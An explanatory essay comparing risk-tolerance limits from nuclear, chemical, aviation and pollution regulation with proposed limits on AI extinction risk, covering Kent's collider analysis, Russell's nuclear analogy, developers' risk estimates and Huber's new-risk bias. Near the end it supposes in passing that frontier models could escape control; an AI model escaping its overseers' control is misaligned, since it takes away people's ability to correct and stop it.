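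A recent recommendation by Ehrhart and colleagues shows how a cluster grows. To set a limit for trains carrying natural gas, they adapted one from a fire-safety standard for gas plants, partly because it fell in the middle of the limits they had surveyed. If the railway regulator adopts their recommendation, anyone who repeats the survey will find one more regulator in the middle.

### Why an individual limit fails when everyone dies together

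Suppose, all the same, that the band is right. It still limits the wrong thing for a hazard that could kill everyone. Let p be each person's yearly risk of death from a hazard, and n the number of people exposed. The expected number of deaths is n × p, however the deaths are distributed. The chance that everybody dies in the same year depends entirely on whether the deaths are linked:

P(everyone dies) = pⁿ if the deaths are independent

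P(everyone dies) = p if one event kills either everyone or no one

With 8 billion people and a p of 1 in a million, both hazards cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people die in almost every year, and the chance of extinction is negligible. If the deaths are linked, there is a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. A regulator who looks only at individual risk must treat the two hazards alike. At the top of the band, 1 in 10,000, the linked hazard would cause 800,000 expected deaths a year and have about a 1% chance of ending humanity within a century.

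For one person who cares only about surviving the year, the two hazards are equivalent, but they differ in what happens to everyone else. Scattered deaths leave survivors who can mourn, investigate and change the rules, and there are later generations. Individual limits were meant to restrict how unequally danger is shared, not to protect these survivors or later generations. A catastrophe that kills everyone shares the danger equally, so it is fair in that narrow sense. The engineer who offers 1 in 10,000 as a rough guide to society's tolerance acknowledges the difficulty. He writes that accepting those odds for a death on site is one thing, and accepting them for poisoning nearby cities is "quite another".

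Limits on individual risk can still rule out some levels of extinction risk. Extinction would kill each person, so nobody's risk of death from AI can be lower than the probability that AI causes extinction. If that probability were above 1 in 10,000 a year, it would exceed even the loosest limit for the public that Ehrhart and colleagues list. This holds even if regulators disagree on a level or didn't reach their limits independently. But it gives only a maximum, and a developer whose models stayed below it would have met a standard designed for people who live near a pipeline.

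### The disagreement over accidents with many deaths

Regulators limit societal risk as well as individual risk because many deaths in one accident are worse than the individual figures indicate. This is a reason for a writer on AI to borrow the limits on societal risk instead of those on individual risk, but regulators do not agree on what the societal limits should be. The table applies the survey's upper limits to accidents that kill 1,000 people or more.

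| Regime | Highest yearly frequency of N or more deaths | At N = 1,000 | Unit to which the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, transport of dangerous goods | 0.1 / N | 1 in 10,000 | Community near a road, railway or port |
| American fire-safety standard for natural gas | 10⁻³ / N | 1 in a million | Plant |
| Hong Kong | 10⁻³ / N | 1 in a million | Hazardous installation |
| Belgium | 10⁻² / N² | 1 in 100 million | Hazardous installation |
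| Netherlands, transport of dangerous goods | 10⁻² / N² | 1 in 100 million | Kilometre of route |
| Netherlands, chemical plants | 10⁻³ / N² | 1 in a billion | Plant |
| Switzerland | 10⁻³ / N² | 1 in a billion | Installation, or 100 metres of road tunnel |

The British and Swiss upper limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Each country also has a lower line, below which the risk is negligible. For an accident with N deaths, this line is 10⁻⁴ / N in Britain and 10⁻⁵ / N² in Switzerland, so at 1,000 deaths it is 1 in 10 million a year in Britain and 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. (Koessler and colleagues quote the British lower figure as 1 in a million, which does not match the formula.) An accident with 1,000 deaths and a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million would therefore be negligible under the British rule and intolerable under the Swiss one.

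Part of the gap arises because the Swiss limit applies to each 100-metre section of a tunnel. A 10-kilometre tunnel has a hundred such sections, and if each were exactly at the limit, the whole tunnel could have an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 10 million years. That is still 1,000 times stricter than the British rule. The disagreement extends beyond these two countries. The consultancy DNV GL, whose study Ehrhart and colleagues summarise, contacted 232 experts and representatives of governments and industry across Europe, and concluded that EU countries do not manage the transport of dangerous goods consistently.

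Because the Swiss line is steeper, the disagreement also grows with the size of the accident. The British rule is 1,000 times looser at 10 deaths and a million times looser at 10,000, where the Swiss line stops. Regulators are closest together on small accidents, but the harms that matter most for frontier AI are large-scale.

Some regulators end the line at a maximum number of deaths. Hong Kong and Belgium treat any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Read literally, these rules would forbid any AI model with even a remote chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Ehrhart and colleagues point out that such a ban requires a frequency of zero, which is hard to prove, and that many analysts therefore continue the line downwards.

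## The argument that consistency requires strict AI limits

The demand that AI be at least as safe as nuclear power has a forerunner in physics. In 1999 the press reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might destroy the Earth. Physicists paid most attention to "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of exotic matter that might absorb ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until they consumed the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. Two groups also calculated upper bounds on its probability from astronomical evidence, and both at first suggested that these bounds alone showed the collider to be safe. Kent (2003) replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000, that the bounds were far too high for a disaster of that size.

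### Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion

Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned at Brookhaven, without destroying it. The Brookhaven group used this fact to derive several upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. The bounds in its revised paper ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions about how strangelets form. The other group's report, from the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to obtain a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

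Kent multiplied these probabilities by the 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60,000 expected deaths

(Older copies of the paper double the probability in the second line by mistake. Kent corrected it in 2015.)

Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone by the world's population gives an average of about 120 deaths. Two common assumptions in risk analysis imply that this chance is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. They are that a gamble is no better than a certain loss of the same average size, and that N deaths together are at least N times as bad for society as one death. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called the multiplication "absurd". After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven group removed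 its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

The bounds were only upper limits on the risk, which may well have been zero. Kent's rule for such cases is to imagine that the risk is as high as the bound allows and ask whether one would still go ahead. This is a fair test of whether the bounds alone were enough, but it doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous, because Kent deliberately left the theoretical arguments out of his assessment.

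For a limit that an experiment ought to meet, he turned to British rules on the disposal of solid nuclear waste, written by the National Radiological Protection Board:

1. The Board capped the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at 10⁻⁵, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it fell below 10⁻⁶. For unlikely natural events that could cause serious radiation injuries, it set a separate cap of 10⁻⁶.
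2. The most exposed group usually numbers between a few people and a few hundred. Kent judged that a typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them, and assumed about five.
3. A 10⁻⁶ chance of killing five people amounts to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
4. An event that kills 6 billion people causes the same number of expected deaths if its yearly probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹), or about 10⁻¹⁵.

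Kent concluded that the annual probability of a global catastrophe should be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion. He then lowered the limit to 10⁻²² to account for people not yet born. If 10 billion people were alive at any given time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, 10¹⁷ lives would be at stake, which is ten million times the present population.

Most of the strictness comes from step 4. The Board's figures describe the risk to an individual. If every person on Earth is allowed to face a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶, then a hazard that would kill everyone at once is also allowed a yearly probability of 10⁻⁶, which is a billion times higher than Kent's limit. He has a good reason to count deaths instead, but that is his own extension of the policy, so a critic can reject his limit without being inconsistent about nuclear waste. His other choices matter much less. Using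 the Board's looser cap would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁴, and assuming 500 deaths per accident instead of five would give about 10⁻¹³.

People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that the deaths were few compared with natural ones. The asteroid risk may also be avoidable, since engineers are studying ways to deflect asteroids.

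### Compton's three in a million

An even looser limit comes from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. She wrote that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of destroying the Earth was above roughly three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies this limit by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 to get about 7,000 expected deaths.

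Whether Compton meant the figure seriously is disputed. The Los Alamos report on ignition argues that it is unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but it gives no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that ignition was impossible. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and never corrected it, though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and thought a risk of that size was about the most he could accept.

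So the evidence that Compton had such a limit is better than the evidence for the calculation. The limit is still a weak precedent, because it comes from a journalist's report of a conversation, fourteen years after the bomb test, and no regulator ever adopted it. Writers on AI find it striking mainly because of what Compton thought was at stake. He told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

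### The argument applied to AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave a short version of the argument in an interview in late 2025. As reported by Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said that if a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. His reasoning needs five premises:

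1. Regulators permit only a very small yearly probability of a nuclear meltdown or a similar accident.
2. AI could cause a catastrophe that kills far more people than such an accident.
3. The more people an event would kill, the lower the probability that regulators should permit.
4. Neither AI's benefits nor anything else about it justifies an exception.
5. The probability of an AI catastrophe is now above the limit that follows from the other premises.

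If all five are true, developers should not continue until they have brought the probability below the limit.

The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published reaches a similar conclusion from oil refining. Reliability engineers plot hazards on a grid of likelihood against severity and look for the worst credible outcome. At a refinery, an exploding reactor is credible but a meteor strike isn't. For AI, he takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and estimates its likelihood using the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. He compares this with the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death that refineries accept.

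He warns against taking the comparison at face value, because the survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, the refinery figure covers one hazard for one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. But a 5% risk spread evenly over a century is still about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times what a refinery would accept for a single death. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge research effort would together cut the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even a 1,000-fold cut would only reduce a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000, well above Compton's limit.

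### Does the nuclear limit lead to Russell's figure?

Russell has started from different figures on different occasions. At a conference in Munich in January 2026, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he put the accepted yearly risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported that he said soon afterwards that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. The American goal for severe core damage is much looser, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One in 10 million is closer to the limits for accidents that kill many people, such as the Dutch limit for reactor accidents with 100 prompt deaths. If Russell had made the same reduction from the American figure, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, a thousand times looser.

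The size of the reduction is even less certain. Few people would deny that extinction should be less likely than a meltdown, but Russell makes it only 10 to 100 times less likely. An event that killed all 8 billion people would be 80 million times deadlier than a meltdown that killed 100. Holding expected deaths constant would therefore give a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the same as Kent's, whereas Russell's limits allow between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year. Russell seems to have had another justification in mind in Munich, where Koch reports that he compared a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction to the risk from an asteroid, which is roughly the test Kent rejected.

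The third premise is therefore right about which way the limit should move, but it doesn't establish how far. Kent and Russell both start from nuclear safety, yet their limits differ by a factor of one million to ten million. Consistency alone also cannot settle whether AI rules should become stricter or nuclear rules looser. Russell's version is at least cautious in one respect, because anyone who accepts his nuclear figure and cares about the number of deaths should find his limit for AI too lenient.

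### Benefits and the duty to justify exceptions

A society might reasonably tolerate more risk from advanced AI than from a nuclear reactor, because AI might cure diseases and speed up science in general, while other power stations could supply the reactor's electricity. Kent answered the same objection about the collider by saying that people who would refuse to let it kill 120 people for certain had already taken its scientific benefits into account. He conceded, though, that weighing benefits might show a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict, because even basic research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. He added that benefits cannot make a risk negligible. Those who rely on them have to admit the risk and argue that it is worth taking.

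AI Impacts reports that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, might accept up to a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That risk amounts to around 160 million expected deaths. Compton, who thought the alternative to building an atomic bomb might be Nazi rule, set a limit more than 6,000 times lower. The benefit needed to justify either risk depends on how much one values the lives at stake.

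Russell thinks people can build superintelligent AI safely, though by a different and more difficult route from the present one. If he is right, a strict limit would postpone the benefits of AI without losing them. The delay could still do serious harm, since people who die of a disease before AI cures it gain nothing from a later cure. Anyone who argues from AI's benefits therefore needs to estimate the years lost as well as the total gain.

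In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratic process. Until regulators do, each developer should state its own tolerance, and should justify and document any significant departure from those of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This is weaker than Russell's conclusion, because a developer could tolerate more risk than a nuclear regulator would if it justified doing so. Campos and colleagues complain that companies now define their tolerance only implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders can't work out what it is.

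The rule is hard to apply unless a developer knows which norm it is departing from. Campos and colleagues cite aviation, but they mistakenly treat the one-in-a-billion limit on a single failure condition as the limit on all catastrophic accidents. A developer that followed their reading would hold itself to a stricter limit than aircraft makers face. By contrast, their sample tolerance for AI is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They offer it only to show the format, but a developer that adopted it would have a lot to justify under their rule.

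### What AI developers say the risk is

The fifth premise needs an estimate of the actual risk. People who run or work for AI companies have supplied several, which Whitworth and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* report:

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
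| Sundar Pichai, Google | By late 2025 | 10% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |

Sam Altman of OpenAI gives no numerical estimate of the risk in these reports. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Russell also says that engineers at leading AI companies have privately told him they put the risk at 60% or 70%, but nobody else can check this.

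Only Hubinger's estimate is for a definite harm over a definite period, so only his converts directly into a yearly figure, which is about 1%. That is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten trillion times Kent's. It is also 100 times the loosest yearly limit on individual risk for members of the public in Ehrhart and colleagues' survey.

Russell is less careful about time in his own multiples. In Munich he compared a 10% chance of extinction with a limit of 1 in 100 million a year and concluded that AI was ten million times too dangerous, although he gave no period for the 10%. In New Delhi he put the factor at 10 to 50 million. His earlier figure of 100,000 to a million is easier to defend, because it implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century.

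When these people gave their estimates, no rule would have stopped their company's work if the number was too high. Some critics suspect that they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Russell replies, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed. A legal limit would instead give companies an incentive to understate the danger. According to MIRI's engineer, no major company has published an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards.

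### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures, then combine such figures to estimate the risk from a whole plant. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count, and there is no accepted theory for calculating the probability of one. The estimates that AI Impacts collected range from about 1%, given by two researchers who call themselves optimists, to near certainty. OpenAI made a cruder version of the objection when it asked a court to exclude Russell's testimony in its dispute with Musk. Its filing called his views "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

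Compton's figure shows how misleading a confidently stated number can be. He reportedly compared a calculated risk of slightly under three in a million with a limit of three in a million, but if Bethe was right, the physicists who did the work had calculated no such risk and the figure was made up. The NRC had similar doubts about much better estimates, and so did not make its core-damage figure a requirement.

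Defenders of the strict argument can reply that the estimates are so far above the limits that they need not be accurate. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 99% chance that Hubinger is wrong and AI poses no risk of extinction. The remaining 1% chance that he is right still gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. To meet Russell's looser limit, the regulator would have to be 99.9999% sure that Hubinger is wrong. Even the optimists' estimate of 1%, spread over a century, is 1 in 10,000 a year.

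This reply is strong, but it would also rule out some things that are probably safe. Very few theories in physics are certain enough to exclude an error at odds of a quadrillion to one, so Kent's limit might have stopped the collider however good the theoretical case was. Kent thought this fear was premature, because further theory and preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk substantially. AI developers have no comparable way of lowering their bounds yet. This makes a very strict limit a greater burden on them, but it hardly makes their systems safer.

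### A degree of belief and a failure rate

Even a well-informed estimate of AI risk differs in kind from an aircraft's failure rate. A rate of one failure per million flight-hours describes what happens to many parts over many hours, while Hubinger's 10% describes how strongly he believes that AI will kill everyone. As Axios points out, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. One good piece of research could reduce it almost to zero, as happened with the Los Alamos physicists' fear of igniting the atmosphere. The risk also accumulates differently over time. A reactor with a constant yearly risk is about twice as likely to fail in twenty years as in ten, but if AI is either deadly or harmless by nature, surviving the first decade would be evidence that the second is safer.

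However, the distinction matters less for deciding whether to go ahead. A person who is 10% confident that a bridge will collapse should stay off it, whether the figure comes from records of similar bridges or from a crack that an engineer can't explain. Established regulation also depends on judgement, including the EPA's assumptions about potency and the guess behind aviation's one-in-a-billion figure. The distinction matters more for enforcement. Two engineers with the same records should reach similar failure rates, but two AI researchers with the same evidence can disagree by a factor of nearly 100, and a court would have no obvious way to choose between them.

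Russell's more recent proposals partly avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on developers. In the NDTV interview he compared safety requirements to a barrier across a track. A company could pass only after showing that its system has the necessary properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. A regulator would then not have to decide whether the risk is 1% or 90%, but would still have to decide what counts as sufficient proof. Aircraft engineers can examine a design for single faults that would cause a crash, whereas AI companies, as Russell said in Munich, have little idea how their systems work. In practice, this requirement would block the most capable systems until researchers found a way to show that they were safe. Russell accepts this, and in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until developers can do it safely.

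## The argument that strict AI limits are a bias against new risks

Russell wants to require AI developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. American regulators already treat many new products this way. In 1983 Peter Huber, a lawyer with a doctorate in mechanical engineering, argued that this practice makes life more dangerous because society tolerates large harms from old technologies while blocking new ones that would do less harm. This is new-risk bias, which means treating a new hazard more strictly than an older one that is equally or more dangerous. If Huber was right, anyone who demands nuclear-style limits for AI may be asking regulators to repeat this mistake.

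### Huber's gatekeepers

Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) distinguishes two ways to regulate a hazard. Under standard-setting, a company operates as it likes until an agency tells it to do better. Under screening, or gatekeeping, the company needs permission before it starts. Huber found that Congress mostly sets standards for old hazards and screens new ones. In his examples, cars and coal burning face standards, while new aircraft and new nuclear plants need a licence. The EPA screens new pesticides but mostly leaves the old ones alone.

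The choice of procedure affects what stays on the market. A standard-setting agency has to produce evidence of harm, as OSHA learned when it lost the benzene case in 1980. The FDA can refuse a new food additive because nobody has shown it to be safe. When evidence is poor, old substances therefore stay on sale while new ones are kept off the market. Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence. A manufacturer will not submit a safe pesticide that needs $20 million of tests if it expects to make only $19 million from it.

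Agencies also give more weight to cost when they regulate old hazards. OSHA's limit on cotton dust had to be "feasible", which the Supreme Court took to mean that it must not threaten the textile industry as a whole. OSHA estimated that 15% of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis, a lung disease, under the limit the court approved. The NRC had no comparable duty to consider the economic effects of refusing to license a reactor.

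Huber blamed politics for the difference. Owners and customers of an existing product notice and complain when a regulator takes it away. People who would have benefited from a blocked product usually never find out. His example was patients who waited years for drugs that other countries had already approved. A strict rule can also lead the public to demand a stricter one, because people take it as a sign of danger.

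The most relevant part of his argument concerns substitutes. Most new products replace older ones, so banning a new product keeps the older one in use. The FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame. It had to judge aspartame against an absolute level of safety and could not lawfully approve it merely for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act despite suspicions about its risks. The FDA also banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no power to compare them with glass bottles, which had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year by exploding.

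Huber wanted a single agency to regulate all the products that compete for the same use and to compare their risks. New products would still be regulated, and one more dangerous than the product it replaced would fail the comparison. His optimism about new technology came from a factual claim, that new products are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". In his later *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, he claimed only that they are safer on average, which leaves room for exceptions.

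Screening new technologies has not always protected worse old ones. Aircraft are one of Huber's examples of a screened technology, yet airliners took over much of long-distance travel and became far safer per mile than cars. Licensing rules may be one reason passengers trusted airliners.

### How a strict rule can raise pollution

The best evidence on new-risk bias comes from American coal plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect forced large new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Exempting existing plants from such rules is called grandfathering. Lawmakers expected the old plants to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018, according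 to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

Such a rule can backfire. Suppose an old plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. It costs $60 million to run this year, and the cost rises by $2 million every year as the plant wears out. A new plant would cost $70 million a year, including construction, and would emit 4,000 tons because its design is better. The owner switches after five years, when the old plant becomes the more expensive of the two.

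Now suppose that a regulator requires new plants, but not old ones, to cut their emissions by 90%, and that this adds $20 million a year to their cost. A new plant would then emit only 400 tons, but the owner would wait 15 years before building it. Over thirty years, the emissions are:

No rule: (5 × 10,000) + (25 × 4,000) = 150,000 tons

Strict rule for new plants only: (15 × 10,000) + (15 × 400) = 156,000 tons

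The strict rule raises total emissions over thirty years by 4%. It lowers the total only after about 32 years, once the cleaner plant has offset the extra emissions from the delay. A milder rule that halved a new plant's emissions for $4 million a year would delay the switch by only two years and cut the thirty-year total to 116,000 tons.

Total emissions would be much lower if the strict rule also applied to the old plant. If a scrubber there cost $30 million a year, the owner would gain nothing by keeping the plant. Replacing it at once would bring the total down to 12,000 tons.

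*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) uses a more general model to set out two conditions necessary for the perverse result. New equipment must be cleaner than old equipment even without the rule, and owners must respond to the extra cost by keeping old equipment longer. Stavins expects the problem to be worst for long-lived assets, such as power plants and buildings.

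### What grandfathering did in practice

Total emissions from cars did rise for a few years. Stavins reports a study by the economist Howard Gruenspecht of the American emission standards for 1981 models. Gruenspecht estimated how strongly prices affected sales and scrapping, and used this to calculate how many old cars the standards kept on the road. Sales of new cars fell by 2–5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, total carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, though nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% and hydrocarbons were 15% below the levels expected without the standards.

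The results for power plants are mixed. One study in Stavins's survey found that regulation delayed the retirement of old plants and that the delay harmed the environment. Another found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, explains how both findings can be true. He modelled the choices of an owner who can scrap a boiler, replace it with one that burns coal or another fuel, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, and then simulated different rules:

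- Making the rule for new boilers 10% stricter from 1985 reduced investment in new boilers, as the theory predicts. But emissions in 1995 were 10% lower, because the boilers that owners decided not to build were mostly coal-fired.
- Making the rule 10% looser led to more new boilers, and emissions were 4% higher.
- Ending the exemption for old boilers cut emissions by 60%. In 1985, 87% of boilers were exempt, so this was a huge change in policy.

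The 60% figure depends on how Heutel represented the law. When he treated it as a tax on total emissions instead of on emissions per unit of fuel, ending the exemption cut emissions by only about 5%, because owners could comply by running their boilers less. He considers that version less realistic, since the actual limits applied per unit of fuel.

Bialek and colleagues compared exempt coal boilers with regulated ones, controlling for boiler characteristics and for state and federal pollution rules. Exempt boilers ran for about 800 more hours a year. They were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to stay in service each year, which reduced their chance of retirement by 84% compared with the average. In 1998 the exempt boilers in the study emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide. In what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Bialek and colleagues estimate that the boilers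 would have emitted 1.6 million tons less without the exemption, and that the extra emissions caused $65 billion of damage that year.

So there is good evidence that exempting old plants did a lot of harm, but much weaker evidence that strict rules for new plants increased pollution. Heutel's simulations suggest the opposite. Someone could accept all of this research and conclude that regulators should have been stricter with old coal plants but no more lenient with new ones. Nash and Revesz (2007) similarly argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives, particularly if owners can modernise old plants without meeting the new standards, and that fairness does not justify such exemptions.

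Some grandfathering is still sensible. Shavell (2008) considers a firm that bought a scrubber five years ago to comply with the rules of the time. A better and cheaper one is now available, but making the firm buy it would cost the full price and gain only the difference in performance. Shavell concludes that regulators should often exempt firms that complied with earlier rules. His reasoning gives much less support to exempting plants that never had a scrubber.

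### Nuclear power against coal

Nuclear power is the best case for the lenient argument, because the coal it would replace kills far more people. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate for coal that amounts to between 1 and 20 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). The statistics website Our World in Data gives about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution, and about 0.03 for nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. On those figures, a coal plant that generates 10 terawatt-hours a year kills about 250 people a year, while a nuclear plant of the same size kills about one person every three years. If fear of accidents leads a town to burn coal for forty years instead of building the nuclear plant, about 10,000 people die.

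Huber thought the division of regulation between agencies helped explain this. The NRC and its contractors had become expert at estimating the risks of reactors, while the EPA, which regulates coal plants, spent far less on estimating theirs. Neither agency had much reason to compare the two, so one of them could keep tightening the rules on the safer technology and drive production towards the more dangerous one. Huber declined to say which was safer, but the figures above leave little doubt that nuclear power is. Even if it were ten times as deadly as it is, it would still be about 80 times safer than coal.

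This doesn't prove that strict regulation caused all those deaths. Cheap gas, slow growth in electricity demand and badly managed construction also held back reactors. Their low death rate came about under strict rules, and nobody knows what it would have been under loose ones. The comparison with coal is also less relevant where a new reactor would compete with wind or solar, which are about as safe as nuclear.

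Governments have nevertheless begun to accept the charge of over-regulation. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its rules. In it he complained that the NRC guarded against remote risks with too little regard for the cost, and that substitutes for nuclear power carry risks of their own, such as pollution. This is almost exactly Huber's argument. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer.

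In Britain, a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that excessive caution and complexity had made nuclear projects slower and more expensive. In 2026 the government promised an expert panel on tolerable risk as part of its response. So far the British debate has been more about how regulators apply their limits than about the limits themselves. ONR's draft principles, for example, keep the existing boundaries for individual risk.

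These reforms are a problem for Russell's side, because a writer who wants AI to meet "the nuclear standard" is borrowing that standard from regulators whose own governments think they have been too strict. But if the NRC loosened its limits tenfold, Russell's limit for AI would also loosen only tenfold, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk would still exceed it by a factor of 100,000.

### What AI would replace

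The investor Marc Andreessen applied the lenient argument to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should not be used until its safety is established, for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale. He thought this was perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. He wrote that slowing down AI would also cause deaths.

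The analogy holds only if AI replaces something more dangerous. Some uses of AI have an obvious predecessor, such as the human driver that a self-driving car replaces. A frontier model has no single predecessor, because people use it to write software, answer medical questions, do research and much else. It may make some of these activities safer, but none of them currently risks killing everyone.

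Perhaps the best candidate for a dangerous incumbent is disease. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, it would save 6 million lives a year. Counting only people alive today, and treating all deaths as equal, this would balance a yearly extinction risk of:

6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,300

This is a serious argument against Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, at least if the benefits depend on taking the risk. It does little to justify the risk if Hubinger is right. A yearly risk of 1% amounts to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than now occur from all causes combined.

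Comparing the risks of AI and its alternatives also requires estimates of both. Huber dismissed critics who said that risks can't be measured, arguing that nobody can rationally control what they can't measure. A defender of AI can't easily combine the lenient argument with the claim that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because without that estimate nobody can tell whether AI is safer than what it replaces.

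The evidence on grandfathering also transfers poorly to AI. New coal plants were cleaner than old ones even before anyone required scrubbers, whereas new frontier models are more capable than old ones and so can do more damage if they escape control or criminals misuse them. A rule that kept companies on older models for longer might therefore reduce the risk. It could backfire if, for instance, the older model was easier to trick into helping an attacker. But companies replace their models much faster than their power stations, so a strict rule on new models is unlikely to keep a weak old one in service for forty years.

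### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Huber's proposal to compare substitutes closely resembles the practice in AI policy of counting only a model's marginal risk. If a model's instructions for making a poison are no better than a library book's, banning the model prevents very little harm. One of Koessler and colleagues' sample thresholds accordingly requires that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

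If the baseline includes other companies' models, the total risk can keep growing even when every developer obeys the limit. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophic biological attack, and that a regulator lets each new model add at most another 1 in 10,000. If the regulator compares every model with a world without AI, and applies the limit to all models together, the total can never exceed 2 in 10,000. If it instead compares each model with the world just before that model's release, each one can add another 1 in 10,000. After thirty releases the total could reach 31 in 10,000, or about 1 in 320 a year.

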